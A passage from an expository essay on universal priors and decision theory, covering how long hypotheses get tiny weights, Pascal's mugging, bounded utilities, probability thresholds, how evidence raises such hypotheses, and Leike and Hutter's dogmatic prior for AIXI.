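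Using the argument against the worry about long hypotheses raises a more awkward difficulty, because the argument assumes that the agent's world has short laws. If the laws take a billion bits, the agent's evidence comes from those laws, and the argument is compatible with its concepts taking a billion bits too. But this is just the situation in which the agent has reason to fear that its prior neglects the truth.

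Hutter constructs the address by first sorting the stars by age. There may have been about 3 × 10^22 of them, so the Sun's position in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. That makes 111 bits, and another 32 would pick out one second of a hundred-year life.

These figures leave out the bits needed to tell the program what counts as a star or a person. Giving coordinates instead avoids the need for those definitions, and Hutter says this takes more bits but still very few. Specifying a cubic millimetre of the observable universe and a millisecond since the Big Bang takes about 370 bits. If the whole universe were 10^100 times larger than the observable part, the coordinates would need only 332 more bits.

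### Chance events

The laws and the address suffice only if the laws determine everything that happens. In a deterministic world, one can describe the state at any time by giving the laws, the starting conditions and the number of steps so far. Aaronson notes in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that after t steps, the number of steps adds only about log t bits to the description. Adriaans calculates that if the universe is deterministic and has taken 10^123 steps since the Big Bang, it has produced only about 400 bits of information.

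According to quantum theory as most physicists understand it, many events are matters of chance. Aaronson says that complexity then grows much faster, as a power of t. Hutter accordingly adds a term for chance to the length of a theory. Applied to concepts, his formula becomes

K(concept) ≤ K(laws) + K(address) + log₂(1/p) + O(1)

where p is the probability, given the laws, that the thinker at that address would arrive at exactly this concept. Suppose chance put a dog in each of the postman's 100 houses with probability one half. Then p is at most 2^-100, and the final term is at least 100 bits. The program must therefore include as much information about the dogs as a plain list would, on top of the laws of physics and the postman's address.

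Not every chance event adds to the length. Trillions of atoms in the postman's body could have moved differently without making any difference to which houses he believes have dogs. Only the events that affect the concept count, and the program can leave the rest to whatever is easiest to compute. A concept that almost any thinker in that position would form, such as that of a prime number, has a p close to 1 and needs hardly any additional bits. (It also has a much shorter program that doesn't mention thinkers at all.)

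One can try to remove the extra term by assuming that every possible outcome happens somewhere. Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* that computing all possible universes takes far less information than computing just one of them, because a very short program can run them all. Max Tegmark similarly argues in *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) that a large enough collection of universes needs no separate statement of starting conditions or physical constants, so he describes the choice as "many worlds or many words".

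But the program still has to locate one thinker. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* compares this to zooming in on the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape generated by a short rule. A small piece can take more bits to describe than the whole shape, because the description must include both the rule and the piece's location. In the same way, the Earth is more complex than a multiverse that contains it. Milan Ćirković makes a similar point against Tegmark in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, arguing that the information in a single branch grows much as it would in any complex system. The bits that described chance events in a single world are now needed to specify which world is meant.

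A shorter encoding would be possible if physical events only appeared random. Hutter reports Schmidhuber's suggestion that a small program generates all of these events. If so, Adriaans's figure of 400 bits applies after all, and every concept anyone has ever formed has an encoding only slightly longer than the laws of physics. Nobody has found such a program, and Hutter observes that finding it would let us predict every quantum event.

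Even if chance is real, a thinker's limited memory restricts how long an encoding their concepts can need. If a thinker has M bits of memory, a program can list the contents of that memory in M bits plus some overhead, so every concept the thinker can store has an encoding of bounded length. This version of the argument needs no assumption about the laws of the universe, but it does assume that a computer could imitate the way the thinker uses the memory. The bound may be enormous. With 10^15 bits of memory (another made-up figure), it allows weights as low as one divided by a number with 300 trillion digits.

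### Concepts with a definition but no program

Some concepts can be defined in a few words even though no program can apply them correctly in every case. One example from the halting problem is "stops eventually", as applied to computer programs. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always correctly identifies which programs stop. The hypothesis that some device is a halting oracle is uncomputable, so it has zero weight under a universal prior.

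Wei Dai raises the general problem in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose we replace programs with descriptions in a richer logical language that can define a halting oracle. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently strong language of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. If an alien claimed to have a device that could tell whether any sentence in the language is true, a prior built on the language would assign the claim zero probability. Dai thinks we would assign it a small positive probability.

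One commenter replied that an agent with an ordinary universal prior could still learn to use a halting oracle. It could test the oracle on many programs and come to predict that those the oracle labels as endless will keep running. The rule that turns the oracle's answers into predictions is computable, so the prior already includes it. The agent never has to consider whether the oracle is right about every program.

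A computable world can also contain a device that imitates a halting oracle over a limited range, and the device adds little to the world's description length. Suppose that k of the first trillion programs on some list eventually stop. A computer given k can run all the programs in parallel until k have stopped, then classify the rest as never stopping. Specifying k takes at most 40 bits, so a device that classifies all trillion programs correctly adds only about 40 bits and a short search routine to the description of a world. The search might take an extremely long time, but running time doesn't count toward description length. Doubling the number of programs adds only about one more bit. Finite imitations of a halting oracle can therefore have quite a lot of prior weight, even though the hypothesis of a perfect oracle has none.

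The famous number Ω uses the same trick. It is the probability that the reference machine will stop when fed random bits. Ω has a one-line definition, but no program can print all its digits. Charles Bennett and Martin Gardner wrote that it "can be known of, but not known, through human reason". *Algorithmic information theory* notes that the first 10,000 binary digits of Ω would be enough to determine whether each program shorter than 10,000 bits stops, including programs that search for counterexamples to many famous conjectures.

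Other definitions pick out an ordinary number that has a program, but only a very long one. The oldest example comes from a paradox credited to the librarian G. G. Berry. "The least number that takes at least twenty words to describe" is itself a description of eleven words, so no number can fit it. The theory of description length avoids the paradox by counting only descriptions that a machine can carry out. There is a least number x with K(x) of at least a million bits, but a computer can't use this definition to find x, because no program can calculate K. If one could, a short program would find x, and K(x) would be less than a million bits.

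Dai's second example uses the same idea. For any probability distribution P over the integers, Dai takes the least integer x such that P(x) is below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of powers, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s. Dai argues that x has a short description, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give it a higher probability than that. By definition, P does not, so no P can be the right prior.

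Commenters replied that the phrase describes x only to someone who can compute P, and that the description's length has to include the length of P. If P is computable but long, x needn't have a short program. If P is a universal prior, no program can compute it, so the phrase doesn't count as a description. Dai answered that we can't be sure physics is computable, so somebody might build a device that finds x and presents it to us.

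With a milder threshold, such as 2^-1000, the number would have only about a thousand binary digits and would fit on a slip of paper. A person who understands the phrase knows no more than the agent does about which digits to expect. Both can write down the definition and reason about it, and so can a short program. But no short program can produce the number itself, just as none can produce the password.

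Dai's demand is harder to meet when it concerns the physics. He wants a method of induction that gives some weight to a truth-telling device for every formal language, or a principled reason to give it none. One commenter objected that no language in a given set can define truth for the whole set, so a method that covers every language may be impossible. A universal prior leaves out some things that people can name, though these could affect its predictions only in a world with uncomputable physics.

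### How low the floor can be

A concept with an encoding of at most L bits has a weight of at least 2^-L. The table gives this lower bound for concepts encoded by specifying their thinkers, counting 370 bits for the address and leaving out the constant.

| What the encoding contains | Bits | Lowest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Laws at Hutter's conjectured length, and an address | 16,370 | 10^-4928 |
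| Laws at ten pages, and an address | 160,370 | 10^-48276 |
| Laws at ten pages, an address and a million even-chance events | 1,160,370 | 10^-349306 |

Most concepts have far more weight than this, because they have shorter programs that don't simulate a universe. When an agent compares two hypotheses that share the same laws, the length of the laws also cancels out, as the length of a shared model of English would. If only one of the two needs a 370-bit address, the odds are about 10^111 to 1 against that one.

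An agent with a universal prior gives some weight to every concept that a computable thinker could use to sort cases. But when a concept has no shorter encoding, its guaranteed minimum weight is too small to keep the agent from neglecting it. If a hypothesis has a weight of 10^-4928, the agent would be de facto unaware of it in any decision where the stakes on it were less than about 10^4928 times the stakes on its rivals.

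## When a tiny probability can be treated as none

One can check for de facto unawareness with a deletion test. One deletes the hypothesis and, as before, its near copies from the prior, scales up the remaining weights to restore the total, and checks whether any choice in a stated class of decisions changes. If none does, the agent is de facto unaware of the hypothesis.

### Ordinary stakes and exact ties

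The simplest decisions are single choices in which nothing the agent does in one branch affects its payoff in another. Suppose that without the hypothesis h, act A is better than act B by D dollars in expectation, while if h is true, B is better than A by d dollars. If h has weight w, putting it back reverses the choice exactly when

w · d > (1 − w) · D

For a tiny w, d must therefore be more than about 1/w times D, so each extra bit in the description of h doubles the stakes needed to reverse the choice. Scaling up the other weights doesn't change which act has the higher expected payoff, because it multiplies both payoffs by the same factor.

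Consider a company that can ship a $10 million cargo by a northern or a southern route. The northern route is better by $100, after allowing for ordinary risks such as shipwreck. Somebody then thinks up a 300-word story in which the ship loses its cargo only on the northern route. At the weight of 10^-542 estimated earlier, the story lowers the value of the northern route by about 10^-535 dollars. The cargo would have to be worth about 10^544 dollars for the story to change the company's choice.

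More generally, h can't change the choice in any decision where no two payoffs differ by more than M dollars and the best act without h leads by at least m dollars, provided its weight is below m/(M + m). If M is 10^15 dollars, more than all the private wealth in the world, and m is one cent, this limit is about 10^-17. Every hypothesis of 57 bits or more has a weight below that. At one bit per character, 57 bits is nine or ten words of English.

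The minimum lead matters because without it, two acts could be tied. Suppose an agent at a keypad can try a single thousand-digit password and loses nothing by trying. On every heavier hypothesis, typing a particular string is worth as much as walking away. The hypothesis that this string is the password has a weight of only about 2^-1000, but that is enough to make typing it the better act. If we delete the hypothesis, the agent has no reason to type the string.

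Such ties are easily broken. With a prize of a billion dollars, the agent would decline to type if typing cost it more than about 10^-292 dollars. A universal prior also contains infinitely many other hypotheses, and some of the shorter ones will usually favour one act or the other. If the stakes are similar under all of them, an 1,800-bit hypothesis can determine the choice only when the shorter ones leave the two acts tied.

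### Betting against a hypothesis

An agent that gives h a weight of 10^-542 has a definite opinion about h. It would risk losing nearly 10^542 dollars if h is true to win one dollar if h is false. If we delete h and tell the agent to treat it as impossible, it would risk any sum. Somebody unaware of h, like the man who forgot the Mexican restaurant, cannot give odds on it.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to excluding possibilities from a decision partly because an agent that has excluded a state won't take any bet on it. With a weight of 10^-542, this makes little practical difference. For a ticket that pays a billion dollars if h is true, an agent with that weight would pay at most 10^-533 dollars, so it too would turn down any ticket with a price. (It would accept a free one, as it would a free guess at the password.)

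At ordinary stakes, then, de facto unawareness looks more like certainty that h is false than like never having thought of h. This can be more dangerous, because a bookmaker who knows that h is true could win the agent's whole fortune by offering it a dollar to stake that fortune against h, unless the agent treated the offer itself as evidence. Someone who had never thought of h might ask what the bet was about before agreeing.

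### Pascal's mugging

Large enough stakes can make even a very small weight decisive. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times its contents. Pascal gives an ordinary promise like this a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that so large a repayment is much less likely. If his probability always fell at least as fast as the promise rose, a bigger promise would never be more tempting.

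The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can deliver any finite benefit. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day of life. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which at Pascal's odds are worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal finds no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

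Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, which connects it with universal priors. In the post, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 people. This number is far larger than 3^^^3, the tower of 3s in Dai's example, but a short program can compute it. The magic powers may add many bits to the description of the hypothesis. But Yudkowsky argues that multiplying 3^^^^3 by a fraction with enough zeros after the decimal point to fill the Bible would make no noticeable difference to it.

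An extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight, but it can increase the stakes by far more than a factor of two. A tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), is 65,536. A tower of five is 2^65536, or about 10^19728, and a tower of six has roughly 10^19728 digits. The numbers four, five and six each take three binary digits to write, so moving from one tower to the next need not lengthen the description at all. If the mugger's story takes 1,800 bits, its weight is 2^-1800, and if the number of lives at stake is a tower of five 2s, the expected loss from refusing is 2^63736 lives.

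One commenter on the post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less, since perhaps the mugger would kill the people only if somebody paid. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The post had already pointed out that unless the probabilities on the two sides cancel exactly, the remaining difference, however small, will control the agent's choice.

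Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" response that keeps classical decision theory. Its name recalls an old reply to Pascal's wager, that for every god who rewards belief there could be another who punishes it. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, finds it suspiciously convenient to suppose that such possibilities always cancel exactly. The objection seems especially apt for a universal prior, which gives two opposite stories equal weight only if their shortest programs are equally long.

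Changing the prior might also help, but it has awkward consequences. One could penalise hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute. *Pascal's Mugging* calls this a hack and asks whether it would commit us to believing that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since that would take less memory to compute. Alternatively, one could lower a claim's probability as the number of lives it involves increases. According to *Pascal's Muggle*, a follow-up post, someone who did this would keep dismissing a stranger's offer to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars, even after the stranger snapped their fingers and made a giant silhouette appear.

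### When expected utility has no value

The mugging involves one unusual offer, but an agent with unbounded utilities and a universal prior has a problem even when nobody makes it an offer. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds a whole number into an unknown environment and receives another number in return. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of trying any new input is undefined if two conditions hold:

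- Each hypothesis has at least a certain positive probability, which a program can calculate from the code for the hypothesis. A universal prior meets this condition, because the shortest program for a function is no longer than whichever program one already has.
- The absolute value of the utility is always at least that of some computable function that has no upper limit.

For the proof, put all programs in a numbered list and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input. B resembles the busy beaver numbers, which measure how much short programs can produce before they stop. No computable function f can stay above B. If one did, some program could find its own position n on the list and print f(n). B(n) would then be at least f(n), contradicting the assumption.

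The program that achieves B(n) can be turned into a hypothesis that matches every past observation, then predicts that the new input will produce an outcome whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value. Because a program can carry out this conversion, the hypothesis's probability is greater than 1/f(n) for some computable function f. B exceeds f infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses each contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility, and the sum can't converge.

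More observations don't help, because the hypotheses in the proof have predicted all the evidence perfectly, so updating never lowers their probability. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and care about the whole sequence of their perceptions. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If a program can also find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

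The deletion test is uninformative for such an agent. The sum diverges with or without the deleted hypothesis, so there is no ranking of policies by expected utility for the deletion to change.

De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care about the world rather than their perceptions of it, or utilities that no program can compute. One could also leave some computable environments out of the prior, although the agent would then be unaware of them in the ordinary sense. According to de Blanc, the simplest remedy is to bound the utility function, which guarantees that the sums converge.

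The deletion test also has a clear answer again when utilities are bounded. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a weight of 10^-542 can contribute at most 10^-542 to the difference between two acts. In Bostrom's story, Pascal would keep his wallet if no outcome could be worth more than 10 quadrillion happy days to him.

Even with bounded utilities, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that ought to take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. Suppose acting at step t has utility 1 − 1/t and never acting has utility 0. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, but any plan to act is worse than a plan to act one step later. To rule out such cases, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens in the very distant future makes very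 little difference to the total.

Some philosophers find a bound on value hard to accept on moral grounds. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that if value levels off, how much it matters to help hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty may depend on how well things went long ago in remote galaxies. They are even more sceptical of a lower bound, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

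*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utilities and gives infinite expected values different sizes. Its example is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so on the usual account a half chance of playing is worth as much as playing for certain, but in the new system it is worth half as much. The system requires either giving up the continuity axiom of expected utility theory or restating it to allow infinitesimal probabilities. Tiny weights still dominate, because a 10^-542 chance of playing has infinite value and so outweighs any finite sum.

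### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

One could leave utilities unbounded and ignore any possibility whose probability is too small. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Monton defends it as "Nicolausian discounting" in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton objects that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Treating very small probabilities as zero, no matter how much is at stake, prevents this.

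If an agent with a universal prior ignored every hypothesis with a probability below one in a quadrillion, it would start by ignoring all hypotheses of 50 bits or more, or about eight words of English. It would ignore nearly everything that people have explained at length, unless evidence had raised the probability first.

Beckstead and Thomas tell a story that shows both the appeal and the drawback of a threshold. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

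Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such choices must have one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure gain for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse an increase in the prize, however great, to avoid a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. With a threshold of one in a quadrillion, the man's choices are reckless for a long time before they become timid. He would accept 34,521 trades, which would leave him almost certain to die that night, and then refuse the next.

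Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks that recklessness, which many philosophers call fanaticism, is the least bad option. Wilkinson says the problems with rejecting it include judgements that are absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. Barrett replies that fanatics have extreme commitments of their own. They can't be completely certain that infinite value is impossible, so they would have to devote their lives to pursuing tiny differences in the probability of obtaining it.

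#### Where to put the threshold

Any particular threshold is hard to justify. Pruss (2022), who is sympathetic to the general idea, calls the threshold in his own version mysterious. Under a universal prior, a threshold set between 49 and 50 bits would count a 49-bit hypothesis in full and ignore a 50-bit one, even though a slightly different reference machine could make the first hypothesis longer than the second.

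Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, finds a less arbitrary boundary for when one must take a small probability into account, though not for when one must ignore it. The boundary relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone accepts that a dominant option is better.

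Tarsney observes that we are very uncertain about how much good and bad there is in parts of the world we can't affect, such as the lives of all past animals. When we add this background to both options, a long shot can dominate a safe bet that it didn't dominate without it. If value is additive and the background has a sufficient chance of extreme values, this happens roughly when the long shot's probability exceeds the safe gain divided by the spread of the background. Tarsney puts the spread at billions of human lives or more.

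With a spread of one billion lives and a safe option that saves one life, the boundary is about one in a billion, which is the weight of a 30-bit hypothesis. The spread would have to be 10^542 lives to lower the boundary to the weight of a 300-word hypothesis. Tarsney's argument therefore supports taking some quite small probabilities seriously, but it gives little reason to do the same for long hypotheses. Below the boundary, Tarsney thinks a range of attitudes is rationally permissible, including nearly ignoring the possibility.

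#### How to divide the possibilities

The outcomes that a plain threshold excludes also depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a half chance of ten more happy years. Treated as a single outcome, its probability is far above any sensible threshold. But those ten years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, and someone who listed them separately would ignore them all.

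The device that prints 01 fifty times and then a list of a thousand random digits raises the same problem. Each possible list has a weight of 2^-1030, but together the lists have a weight of about one in a billion. An agent that ignored anything with a weight below one in a quadrillion would ignore every list if it considered them individually, but not if it considered the claim that one of them will appear. Similarly, in the deletion test, deleting any one list changes no ordinary decision, but deleting all of them removes about a billionth of the total probability, which could matter if several billion dollars were at stake.

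In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), Cibinel challenges the view that we should ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and ignoring all of them would make no sense. Supporters of a threshold therefore need a procedure for deciding which ones to keep. Cibinel argues that some procedures bring back the fanatical verdicts that the threshold was supposed to prevent, and that the others have different faults.

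Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting, although they don't endorse it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. A payoff counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or the chance of doing at least that badly, is less than one in a million. The agent compares acts by their expected value given that the payoff isn't extreme, and considers extreme payoffs only to break ties. Describing the same payoffs in more detail makes no difference, because the method depends only on their order and probabilities.

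At ordinary stakes, an agent that discounted tails would behave much like an agent with a universal prior. It would take a free guess at the password, and it would refuse to give the mugger its wallet. Pruss proposes a related method that caps extreme payoffs instead of ignoring them. If T is the highest payoff that isn't extreme, the agent counts anything better than T as worth T, and it treats very bad payoffs the same way.

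Even so, Tarsney shows that a small difference in probability can decide a choice under tail discounting. Suppose one act gives a 0.499999 chance of 1,000,001 happy days and otherwise one day. The other gives a 0.500001 chance of 1,000,000 days and otherwise none. The second act is better by one day in expectation, entirely because it gives a slightly higher chance of the large prize. Since both acts make a large prize quite likely, no payoff is extreme, and tail discounting recommends the second act, as ordinary expected value does. Similarly, if a vast prize is already fairly likely, a long hypothesis on which some act would secure it can affect the choice. An agent that discounts tails is therefore not de facto unaware of every long hypothesis.

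#### Many small risks

People who ignore small risks one at a time may end up running a large one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* notes that the risk of dying on any single drive is tiny, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. The essay suggests adding up the risk over a whole policy of wearing or not wearing a seatbelt, then comparing the total with the threshold. Pruss regards the long run as perhaps the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, since nobody should entirely dismiss the possibility of living forever, but thinks trimming may be able to answer it.

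A driver faces a fresh chance of a crash on every journey, but if a long hypothesis about the laws of nature is false, it is false every time. Facing the same choice a million times multiplies both D and d by a million and leaves w unchanged, so the hypothesis affects the whole series only if it would have affected a single choice. Small weights can add up only when the choices involve many different hypotheses.

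Tarsney describes a sequence of trades in which such small probabilities do add up, and a stricter rule than tail discounting goes wrong. Under the stricter rule, an agent always prefers a sure improvement to a small enough change in the probability of something much better or worse. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities, and the agent ignores any change that affects only one of them. The agent starts with several thousand happy days in each. The first trade adds one day in every possibility but takes 1,000 days away in the first. The second trade does the same, but takes the 1,000 days from the second possibility, and so on. Under the rule, the agent prefers each new position to the one before, so it makes every trade. After 1,000 trades, each possibility has gained and lost 1,000 days, and the agent is back where it started.

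A sequence like this would take about a quadrillion trades if the threshold were one in a quadrillion. Tarsney accepts that this makes the agent hard to exploit, but still considers trading in a circle a serious drawback. An agent could avoid the circle by considering the whole sequence before making the first trade, as a driver might adopt a policy about seatbelts.

#### Neglect as a policy

An agent that maximises bounded expected utility without a threshold neglects an 1,800-bit hypothesis only when the stakes are small enough relative to the margin between the other options. A plain threshold would make it neglect the hypothesis regardless of the stakes or the margin. De facto unawareness would then be a deliberate policy rather than a side effect of small weights. The agent could still describe the hypothesis and say how improbable it was. If the threshold applied to current rather than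 prior probabilities, the agent could also start considering the hypothesis once there was enough evidence for it.

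## How evidence raises a long hypothesis for an agent that updates

An agent that updates from a universal prior may at first give a long hypothesis too little weight to affect its decisions at any ordinary stakes. If the hypothesis keeps predicting better than its rivals, its weight grows until it does affect them. In the meantime, the hypothesis's description length limits how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of the hypothesis.

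### How much a low weight can cost

Log loss is a standard score for forecasts. If a forecaster assigns probability p to what happens, the loss is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a quarter gives 2 bits, and certainty gives zero. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive digits, so the losses on the digits add up to −log₂ of the sequence's probability.

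Any hypothesis ν with weight w puts a floor under the universal mixture ξ, as the coin-tossing hypothesis did earlier. For every sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x)

and taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) − log₂ w

The left side is the total loss of an agent that predicts with the mixture. The first term on the right is the total loss of someone convinced of ν from the start. The agent's loss therefore exceeds that person's by at most −log₂ w bits, which is K(ν) bits when the weight is 2^-K(ν). Sterkenburg points out that this bound holds on every sequence, however long, so it doesn't depend on ν being true.

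Suppose a hypothesis of 1,800 bits predicts every digit correctly and with certainty. The agent's total loss is at most 1,800 bits. If it always guesses the digit it thinks more likely, each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to its loss, because it gave the actual digit a probability of one half or less. It therefore makes at most 1,800 wrong guesses, even if it guesses forever.

A similar result covers probabilistic hypotheses. If ν is true, the expected sum of the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and the true ones is at most K(ν) · ln 2, or about 1,250 for an 1,800-bit hypothesis. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, add that no useful guarantee is possible about how accurate the agent's prediction will be at a particular moment. The errors may come late, because if two hypotheses agree on the first million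 digits, those digits provide no evidence for one over the other.

### A handicap of 1,000 bits

Suppose the program for a hypothesis H is 1,000 bits longer than the program for its rival R. The odds on H start at 2^-1000 to 1. Each observation multiplies them by the probability that H gave it, divided by the probability that R gave it. In logarithms,

log₂(odds on H) = −1,000 + Σ log₂(H's probability / R's probability)

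where the sum runs over the observations so far. How long H takes to draw level depends on how sharply the observations separate the two.

| How far each observation favours H | Bits gained per observation | Observations needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 0.14 | 7,273 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 9.97 | 101 |
| 2^1000 to 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

The agent changes its mind suddenly. If each observation favours H two to one, the odds are still about a million to one against H after 980 observations, but about a million to one in its favour after 1,020. Much longer hypotheses can recover in the same way. A concept whose encoding simulates a world with laws of the length Hutter conjectured could have a weight as low as 10^-4928. Offsetting that weight would require 16,370 bits of evidence. If one observation a minute favoured the concept two to one, this would take less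 than twelve days.

The agent can act on a hypothesis before believing it. In the cargo ship example, a $10 million cargo is at stake against a $100 advantage, so the company changes its choice once the odds on the 300-word story exceed one in 100,000. If the story has a handicap of 1,800 bits and each report favours it two to one, the choice changes at the 1,784th report, 16 reports before the odds are even.

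Real evidence is often weaker and more mixed. Let H be a long story about how a particular person loaded a coin so that it lands heads two times in three, and let R be the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Each head favours H by four to three, and each tail favours R by three to two. If the coin is loaded as H describes, H gains about 0.08 bits per toss on average, so it needs roughly 12,000 tosses to make up 1,000 bits.

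Even after H becomes more probable than R, it remains less probable than a much shorter hypothesis, which is only that the coin lands heads two times in three. Every toss supports H and the shorter hypothesis equally, so H never catches up. The details of the story become probable only with evidence that the shorter hypothesis predicts less well, such as fingerprints or a receipt for the loaded coin.

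A single detailed observation can raise a long hypothesis as much as a thousand less informative ones. Suppose H predicts exactly which thousand binary digits will appear on a screen at noon, and every shorter hypothesis treats them as coin tosses. If those digits appear, the observation favours H by 2^1000 to 1. But if H is long because its program contains a list of the digits, this gain only offsets the prior weight H lost by including the list. Anyone could write such a hypothesis afterwards for whatever digits had appeared, and it would have no advantage over coin tossing until it predicted something else.

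Chernov and colleagues give an example in which one observation supplies millions of bits. A world shows the same picture over and over, 512 by 512 pixels in full colour, and the picture is random. A program for this world has to contain the picture, which takes about 6.3 million bits, so the general bound would allow the agent an enormous number of errors. Any sensible observer would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Chernov and colleagues prove that after n observations x, the agent's further loss compared with ν is at most

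K(ν | x) + K(n)

plus a constant, where K(ν | x) is the length of the shortest program for ν that can use the past observations as input. Once the agent has seen the picture, "the same again" describes the world in a few bits.

Similarly, the agent can become more confident in a particular thousand-digit password if it finds that string on a slip of paper labelled "password". For this it needs only the short hypothesis that such labels are usually accurate.

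### Starting from zero

If H started with a weight of zero, no amount of evidence would raise it, so theorists distinguish sharply between a small weight and none. A prior that gives the truth any positive weight contains a "grain of truth". Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that such a prior guarantees that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities, even in a world where the future doesn't resemble the past. The size of that weight affects how long convergence takes.

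The deletion test can therefore give different results for early and late decisions. Before the evidence arrives, deleting H and its near copies changes no choice at ordinary stakes. After 1,020 observations that each favour H two to one, an agent with the original prior bets on H, while an agent whose prior lacks H and its near copies still bets on R or something like it. An updateful agent may therefore be de facto unaware of H today but not over its whole life.

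### Lives that are too short

An agent may not live long enough to benefit. Suppose it will see only 1,000 binary digits and the true hypothesis takes 1,800 bits. A forecaster who treats every digit as a coin toss loses exactly 1,000 bits, so a guarantee of falling at most 1,800 bits behind is useless. Leike and Hutter similarly point out that if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than the agent's lifetime, nothing guarantees that the agent will guess right even once.

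For an agent that sees one digit at a time, the relevant lifetime is the number of digits it sees. An agent that sees pictures may receive more than 1,800 bits in its first observation, but only the bits that distinguish the true hypothesis from its rivals raise its weight relative to theirs.

Leike and Hutter also construct an extreme case, which they call the indifference prior. The agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps. On their reference machine, every program begins with an m-bit scrambling pattern. Wherever the pattern has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the simulated world responds. All 2^m patterns have equal weight and each bit affects only one action, so the agent can't learn from past steps whether its next action will be swapped. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the agent never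 has a reason to prefer one action to the other.

Every program on this machine is more than m bits long, and Leike and Hutter regard the machine as unnatural. The construction also depends on the lifetime, because if the agent cared about later steps too, it would expect its actions to work normally after the pattern ended and would no longer be indifferent between all policies.

### Evidence that the agent never gathers

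A forecaster sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, so its prior can lead it to avoid the evidence that would correct that prior. This happens to AIXI on the machine that Leike and Hutter designed to make it follow an arbitrary policy. They call the resulting prior dogmatic, and it has this effect even though its penalty on the true hypothesis is small.

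The construction assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. It starts with any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small number ε, such as one in 1,000.

1. Define a world ν that gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does, as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, the reward in ν is zero forever.
2. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ. It is still universal, because every hypothesis keeps a positive weight. With ε at one in 1,000, no hypothesis loses more than a factor of 2,000, which is 11 bits.
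3. Let the agent follow π. Nothing it sees can count against ν, so the share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99.9 per cent.
4. Compare the options at the next step. If the agent keeps following π, its expected reward is the same under ν as under ξ. If it departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it expects at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

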